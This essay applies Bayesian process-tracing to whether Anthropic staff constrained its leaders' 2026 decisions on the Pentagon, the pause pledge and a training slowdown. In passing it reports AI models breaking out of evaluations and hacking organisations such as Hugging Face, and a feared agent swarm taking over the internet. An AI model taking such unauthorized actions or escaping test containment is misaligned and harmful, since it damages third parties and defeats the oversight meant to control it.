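The terms of the change don't point to staff pressure either. Critics outside the company asked Anthropic to let signers disclose their agreements, and McCandlish gave signers that permission in the same LessWrong discussion. McCandlish, the only leader who explained the decision in public, credited the mission and asked readers to keep up the pressure on AI companies, but gave no particular credit to staff.

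The comparison with OpenAI also weakens the case that Anthropic's unusual staff explain its retreat. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* recorded that OpenAI was releasing former employees from its own terms in the same period, so two companies with different staff retreated within weeks of each other. However, OpenAI was under much heavier pressure because the scandal was about its own contracts and its staff's vested shares. Anthropic acted before anyone had publicly accused it, which fits a sincere change of mind, a wish to avoid similar accusations, or questions from staff.

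The scandal very probably influenced when Anthropic acted. The public evidence barely changes the probability that staff forced the decision, and there is no sign that leaders resisted it once the subject came up. Messages sent between 17 May and 1 June would be the best evidence, especially of who first raised the matter and whether any leader argued for keeping the terms.

### Are the numbers arbitrary?

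One objection is that an outsider could choose 0.4 and 0.1 to get whatever answer he liked. Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that researchers can't assign such probabilities unambiguously, and that assigning them to complex evidence involves a good deal of arbitrariness.

The results can also look far more certain than the evidence justifies. One sceptical political scientist tried the method on an invented murder with two suspects. The evidence was a sighting of the first suspect's car near the scene, a receipt placing the second at a distant restaurant, and a voice mail in which the second asked the victim to come to a nearby office. She started with equal probabilities for three explanations and ended up 92% sure that the second suspect had lured the victim there for the first to kill, even though nothing in the evidence linked the two suspects.

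Defenders reply that people who judge a case without numbers make the same assumptions but leave them unstated. In *A Seminal Achievement*, Bennett (2022) credits his colleague Macartan Humphreys with pointing out that the method makes visible the judgements researchers had to make anyway. Fairfield and Charman expect the method to be most useful for finding exactly where two people disagree.

The murder case supports this reply. The car and the receipt were equally probable whether the first suspect had acted alone or with the second, so they couldn't help the analyst choose between those explanations. Her choice rested entirely on the voice mail, which she had judged 12 times as probable if the two had colluded, so a reader who doubts her conclusion can question that number. If she had judged the voice mail only twice as probable, the 92% would have fallen to 67%.

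The same check works on the Anthropic example. Ignoring the concession after the protest would lower the final probability only from 64% to 57%, while ignoring the memo would lower it to 31%. The conclusion depends mostly on how often a leader who privately favoured a delay would write a memo against it. People who disagree about that could look at Amodei's other memos to see whether he tends to argue for positions he doesn't hold.

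This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a reader who remembers only "64%" may take it for a measurement. Fairfield and Charman suggest that researchers can publish their likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own starting probabilities. With the ratios used here, a reader who began with a 10% probability that staff had constrained the decision would end at 37%, and one who began at 50% would end at 84%.

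## The tests applied to three decisions of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic refused terms the Pentagon demanded, dropped a pledge to pause training, and later slowed some of its own work. An outsider judging whether staff constrained these decisions should start with what the leaders wanted beforehand. Public evidence of what they wanted is fairly clear for the Pentagon's terms, nearly absent for the pledge, and mixed for the slowdown.

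### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

The US military wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and kept to them through a public quarrel in late February. The Information reported that the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk on 4 March, which would cut it off from military work, and that Anthropic promised to fight the designation in court.

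Dario Amodei appears to have wanted to refuse. He had protested in public, at some risk to the business. The leaked memo is weak evidence of this, because he wrote it for his staff, and a chief executive who feared them might have taken the same tone. Anthropic's conduct after the leak is better evidence. Amodei apologised for the memo while the government was threatening his company with serious harm, yet Anthropic still planned to sue rather than accept the terms. If fear of his staff had been his only reason to refuse, the threat would have given him a good excuse to accept.

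Albergotti, who drew on people involved in the White House's discussions of the dispute, described no Anthropic leader who favoured accepting the terms. Those people would know more about the White House than about Anthropic's board, so a founder or director could have argued for accepting without them hearing about it.

Before the leak, the White House was looking for a way to calm the dispute, so the leaders may have been more willing to compromise than their public position suggested. Suppose, hypothetically, that they would have let Claude help choose targets if an officer approved every strike, but insisted on a complete ban because they expected engineers to resign. Staff would then have constrained the details of the refusal, though not the refusal itself. There is no public sign that this happened, and the leak damaged the talks before outsiders could see what the leaders would accept.

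Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had blamed Amodei personally, did mention the staff on a podcast on 6 March. He said that Claude might have a policy bias that came from "their constitution, their culture, their people". (The constitution is the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude to have.) But Michael was explaining why he didn't want Lockheed Martin to design weapons with Claude, so he was talking about who had shaped the model, not who had made Amodei refuse.

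Outsiders know little about staff opinion, but Axios' source described engineers who were uneasy about working with the Pentagon, and no known group of employees argued for accepting its terms. Staff therefore probably agreed with Amodei and other leaders. If so, outsiders can infer little from the refusal about whether staff constrained the decision, however much Anthropic lost by refusing.

Staff could still have made the refusal easier. A chief executive whose engineers support him can defy a government without worrying that they will revolt, whereas ordinary engineers might have pressed him to keep the contract. Even if worried staff helped a cautious leader in this way, that wouldn't show they could stop a reckless one. An outsider can be fairly confident that staff did not force the refusal, but much less confident that they had no effect on the terms Anthropic would have accepted.

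### Dropping the pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 24 February, three days before Amodei sent his memo. Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' capabilities. According to Mentat, an anonymous website, the new version makes pausing depend on whether Anthropic judges itself to be leading the race. The site's writer added that the safeguards against biological and chemical weapons stayed, and that Anthropic made the change during record fundraising, not a crisis.

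There is hardly any public evidence of what staff thought at the time. Mrinank Sharma left 15 days before the new version took effect, but he named no decision in his farewell letter, so the timing alone doesn't show that he left because of the change. Shaya Zarkesh, who was working at Anthropic in February, later criticised the company for weakening its commitment. He says he recognised his bias only after leaving, so he may not have objected at the time.

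The finished policy is Y(1), the decision the leaders made. To judge whether staff constrained it, outsiders would need to know what the leaders would have published without staff pressure. At least four histories could have produced the same text:

| What leaders first wanted | What staff wanted | How they reached the conditional pause | Role of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge at all | The old pledge | They compromised | Staff constrained leaders |
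| A conditional pause | The old pledge | Leaders overruled staff | Staff lost |
| A conditional pause | A conditional pause | They agreed | Staff consented |
| The old pledge | A conditional pause | Leaders gave way | Staff constrained leaders towards more risk |

In the first history, staff saved part of a promise that leaders had meant to abolish. Outsiders would see only that the promise had become weaker, and many would conclude that Anthropic's staff were powerless. They would be comparing the new policy with the old one, when the relevant comparison is with the policy the leaders had planned.

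Staff may also plausibly have consented to the revision. Jacob Coxon thought Anthropic's staff believed they had to build powerful AI first because nobody else would act responsibly. Someone who believes that has a reason to dislike a promise to stop while less careful rivals continue. Such an employee could worry a great deal about AI and still welcome the revision, so outsiders can't infer how many employees opposed it from how many were worried.

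But the lack of a public revolt doesn't show that staff consented. Employees had no vote on the policy, and those who argued against a draft would normally have had to keep it confidential. Some may also have let the pledge go to save their influence for the Pentagon dispute, which peaked that same week and which they may have thought more urgent. Staff can threaten to resign over only so many things at once.

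An outsider's estimate of staff influence should be about the same after reading version 3.0 as before. Leaders getting their own way would explain both February decisions, the refusal and the weaker pledge, but so would leaders and staff agreeing on both. It is also easy to explain how staff could have forced the refusal but failed to save the pledge in the same week. For example, they may never have tried to save it.

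### Slowing down alone

Anthropic's leaders had called for slower AI development before the slowdown began. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) recounts that on 4 June the company called on the major AI laboratories to slow or temporarily pause work on their most advanced models. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the Tech Trenches blog, points out that Anthropic's pledge at that time applied only if every rival did the same. The leaders were on record as favouring a joint slowdown, but not as willing to slow down alone, so it is most plausible that staff constrained them where Anthropic later acted alone.

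| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Anthropic halts external cybersecurity evaluations |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organisations |
| Mid-August | OpenAI pauses some of its training |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports that it paused some training and moved engineers to security work |
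| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress and promises to admit outside evaluators |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 26 October | Anthropic's S-1 mentions a delayed training run |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading |
| 24 November | Axios reports alarm among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| 30 November | Amodei describes the training delay and other voluntary steps |

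### The summer halts and the employees' letter

Anthropic stopped the external evaluations two days after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's models had broken out during the same kind of test, so Anthropic had an obvious reason to suspend its own. It then reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Leaders who were not especially concerned about staff opinion would probably have taken the same step, if only to avoid another hack and a lawsuit.

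The measures that Anthropic reported on 31 August required it to give up more. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) gives the details. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to teams working on security, reliability and privacy, and assigned pretraining researchers to work on safeguards. Its product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs.

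Many employees probably welcomed this. At the meetings after the Hugging Face attack, many employees of several AI companies had agreed that the industry was building AI too fast, according to The Irish Times. But the leaders had just learned that their own model had broken into other people's systems. Evidence that alarming can change leaders' minds without staff pressure, so we can't infer from the timing that staff pressure was necessary.

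More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed an open letter that summer called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the development of the most advanced AI if necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the training pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI as a direct result of the letter. One was Roon, a commentator many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, who asked on X whether the pauses were a success for the letter.

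The letter is a poor example of staff constraining leadership, because Amodei signed it, as did his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. Leaders rarely change their minds that quickly, so the companies' leaders had probably seen the letter and agreed to it before publication. It was also consistent with what Anthropic had said in June, and it asked the government to act, not the companies.

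Staff may have pressed the leaders earlier, while the organisers were collecting names. A chief executive who knows that hundreds of his employees are about to sign a letter may prefer to join them. Or the leaders may have agreed to sign only if the wording was milder, in which case they constrained the staff. The organisers' drafts and the dates of the signatures would help outsiders tell which happened.

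### The essay that followed Coxon's resignation

Amodei published his essay on the Saturday after Coxon resigned, when some AI workers were urging their executives to pause development. The dates give some support to the idea that the resignation caused the essay.

If Amodei was going to publish the essay anyway, and was equally likely to do so on any day in the six weeks after 31 August, the chance of it appearing in the four days after Coxon resigned would be about 10%. If the resignation prompted him to publish, the chance might be 50%, about five times as high. An outsider who began with a 25% probability that Coxon prompted the publication would then raise it to about 63%. These figures are illustrative and concern only the timing of publication. Amodei could have finished a draft in August and released it when public attention was high.

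The contents look less like a concession. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind since the summer. AI was speeding up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had persuaded him that a more capable swarm of AI agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He credits neither Coxon nor the employees asking for a pause, but a chief executive about to sell shares would be unlikely to write that his staff had forced him to act.

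Amodei also refused the main thing those employees wanted. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, only that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it. The one step he promised to take alone was to let evaluators work inside the company, which he compared to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Fortune's summary of the employees' letter mentions no such demand. Amodei did take the essay's title phrase from the employees' campaign and link to its website. But he had signed the letter himself, so borrowing the phrase could reflect agreement as easily as deference.

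Ten days later Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, ten days before the listing. Tech Trenches notes this timing and takes the releases as a sign that the slowdown didn't affect the products that bring in money. That is a fair criticism of the essay but weak evidence that staff lost an argument. Outsiders don't know when Anthropic first planned to release Opus 5.5 or whether its safety teams objected. Staff may have been much more worried about models that the company had not released.

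### The delayed training run

Zarkesh mentioned in November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, and Amodei soon gave the company's account. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he explained the delay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could then provide, so it moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He considered six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

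Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists several other steps by Anthropic. The company had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making the next one more capable. Smaller-scale research continued during the pretraining delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

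Of the steps Anthropic took in the three cases, these are the most likely to reflect staff constraint, because Anthropic took them without waiting for its rivals. thezvi had concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would not limit the pace of frontier development on its own, beyond admitting evaluators, yet the same filing disclosed the delay. Staff or something else may have pushed the leaders further than they had publicly promised to go. But Amodei had already written in September that companies should take adequate time over safety, so the delay is hardly a reversal.

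*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some wanted to keep those models inside the companies, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several at the leading companies felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. This is the clearest evidence in 2026 of a contested question, but Mills did not separate Anthropic's employees from OpenAI's, so outsiders can't tell how strong the disagreement was at either company.

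According to Tech Trenches, the S-1 of 26 October already mentioned that Anthropic had recently decided to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. The leaders therefore made that decision at least four weeks before Mills' article appeared. The article did not cause the delay, even though it came out six days before Amodei's account. The debates Mills described could still have influenced the leaders if employees were already having them in September or October.

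Anthropic's stated reasons changed slightly in the meantime. In the S-1, as Tech Trenches quotes it, the purpose was to protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft. By 30 November, Amodei's reasons also included better alignment, which is much closer to what worried the employees in Mills' article. Staff may have persuaded him to use the delay for alignment as well. Or alignment may have been a reason all along, and the lawyers who wrote the risk warning for investors saw no need to mention it.

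The length of the delay doesn't show whether staff influenced it, because no known group of employees asked for six weeks. Those who wanted to stop training altogether got much less. The pause in general releases is closer to what staff wanted, but Tech Trenches describes it as a hold on some newer models until Anthropic improves the filters that detect misuse. An Anthropic spokesperson had also told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, which answers the employees who favoured doing that.

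The writer of Tech Trenches raises a more basic objection to the evidence about the delay, which is that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or can check when pretraining starts. He accepts that the schedule changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But if, for example, the new data centre or the training data would not have been ready until mid-December anyway, the decision accounted for only part of the six weeks, and staff could have caused at most that part.

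Amodei may also have given indirect evidence that leaders anticipate what staff want. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He claims that those companies then almost always became more interested in the practice. If he believes that rivals change their practices to attract researchers, he presumably knows that Anthropic could lose researchers by behaving worse. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that candidates might cite a practice just to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead everyone about how much recruits care. He also thinks that circumstances sometimes force Anthropic's decisions in ways that are not obvious. That may be true, but he doesn't name staff as the cause or the delay as an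 example.

### The listing and the politicians

The stock market listing could explain some of the slowdown, but people disagree about whether it encouraged or discouraged slowing down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed to slow it down. A company in the lead has something to gain from a rule that keeps every company in its current position. The June call for a pause also came days after Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for its listing, and a reputation for responsibility may have helped the company attract investors.

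Slowing down unilaterally is harder to explain this way, since it gives rivals time to catch up. In *Will Anthropic slow down?*, Heath (2026) thought OpenAI's August pause might have caused a strong market reaction if the company's shares had been publicly traded. Leaders who expected such a reaction would have had a reason not to pause before selling shares.

Investors did not punish Anthropic for the delay. The Associated Press reported that the shares rose 15.9% on 30 November (*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, WPXI). Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. It also can't show how much the leaders expected to lose when they made the decision at least five weeks earlier.

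Political pressure increased over the same months. After Coxon resigned, Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley called for investigations, and Representative Ro Khanna wanted a new agency to regulate AI. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reported that more members of Congress demanded action after Mills' article. By then, however, Anthropic had already chosen to delay the training run. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) observed that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing. Leaders who expected regulation might have wanted to show that they could restrain themselves.

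This pressure overlaps with the staff's, because politicians paid attention partly in response to warnings from employees and former employees. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear from them directly. If Coxon's resignation alarmed senators, and fear of those senators led Amodei to delay a training run, then an employee's action changed the decision. But the same resignation might have had no effect if Congress had not been ready to respond, so the delay would be due to both staff and Congress.

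Some of the criticism came from people close to the staff. Nolan reported that prominent figures in the AI safety community, from which Anthropic recruited many early employees, broke with the company before the listing. The protesters outside its headquarters on 19 November wanted a ban on using AI to build ever more powerful AI without human involvement. Eleven days later, Amodei announced the 14-day wait and called it a first step towards a speed limit on that process. So outsiders who know what staff wanted must also consider that people outside the company wanted much the same thing.

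### Why OpenAI's pauses settle so little

OpenAI slowed down too. In August it paused some of its training and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Heath reported that Sam Altman was concerned about "various degrees of misalignment", and that OpenAI's extra monitoring increased the compute needed for the monitored work by about 20%. KTVU reported that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its researchers had raised safety concerns.

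Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff had not taken the danger to heart as Anthropic's had. If he was right, a company with less worried staff took similar steps, so Anthropic's unusual hiring was probably not necessary for a slowdown. The comparison is much less useful for deciding whether staff pressure mattered at all, because employees at both companies were pressing their leaders.

| Explanation | Anthropic slows down? | OpenAI slows down? |
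|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's unusually worried staff forced its leaders | Yes | No |
| Staff across the industry pressed their leaders | Yes | Yes |
| The hacking incidents alarmed leaders | Yes | Yes |
| Politicians threatened to regulate | Yes | Yes |

Both companies slowed down, which counts against the first explanation but doesn't help distinguish among the other three, because employees of both had signed the letter and both had hacking incidents. Altman told OpenAI's employees in September that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, but he could have been giving in to them or telling them what he already thought.

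Even the evidence against the first explanation is weaker than the table suggests. OpenAI's models carried out the worst known attack of the summer, so its leaders had more reason to be frightened than Anthropic's did. Perhaps an incident that severe was enough to slow OpenAI even with ordinary staff, while a milder incident slowed Anthropic only because its staff were unusually worried. The companies also watched each other. OpenAI announced its August pause about two weeks before Anthropic reported its own, and Heath was already asking what would make Anthropic do the same.

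A better comparison would be a company that had a serious incident but whose staff stayed quiet. Google and Meta also disclosed incidents, but their employees signed the letter too. Without such a company, an outsider has to rely on evidence from inside Anthropic. METR, the evaluation group, may have some. WPXI reports that Anthropic invited METR's researchers to examine internal data and interview staff. If the researchers asked employees what they wanted the leaders to do, and recorded the answers before the leaders decided, their notes would be more useful than any comparison with OpenAI.

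The hacking incidents probably explain the July and August halts. Coxon's resignation may well have affected when Amodei published his essay, but its contents mostly fit what he and the company had already said. Staff influence is most plausible for the training delay, and staff could just as easily have persuaded leaders as pressured them.

| Decision | Verdict | Confidence | Missing document that could change it |
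|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Leaders and staff probably agreed, so the refusal is little evidence of constraint | Fairly high for the refusal, low for the details of any compromise | Notes from the talks in which leaders were ready to accept a deal but rejected it because they feared the staff's reaction |
| Dropping the pledge to pause | Undetermined: staff may have won a compromise, lost or agreed | High that the public evidence can't settle it | Dated drafts of version 3.0 with comments from staff and replies from leaders |
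| The slowing steps of July to November | Incidents and leaders' existing beliefs explain most of them. Staff probably had some influence, but constraint is unproven | Moderate for the summer halts, low for the training delay | The original training schedule, with dated recommendations from staff and a leader's written argument for starting in November |
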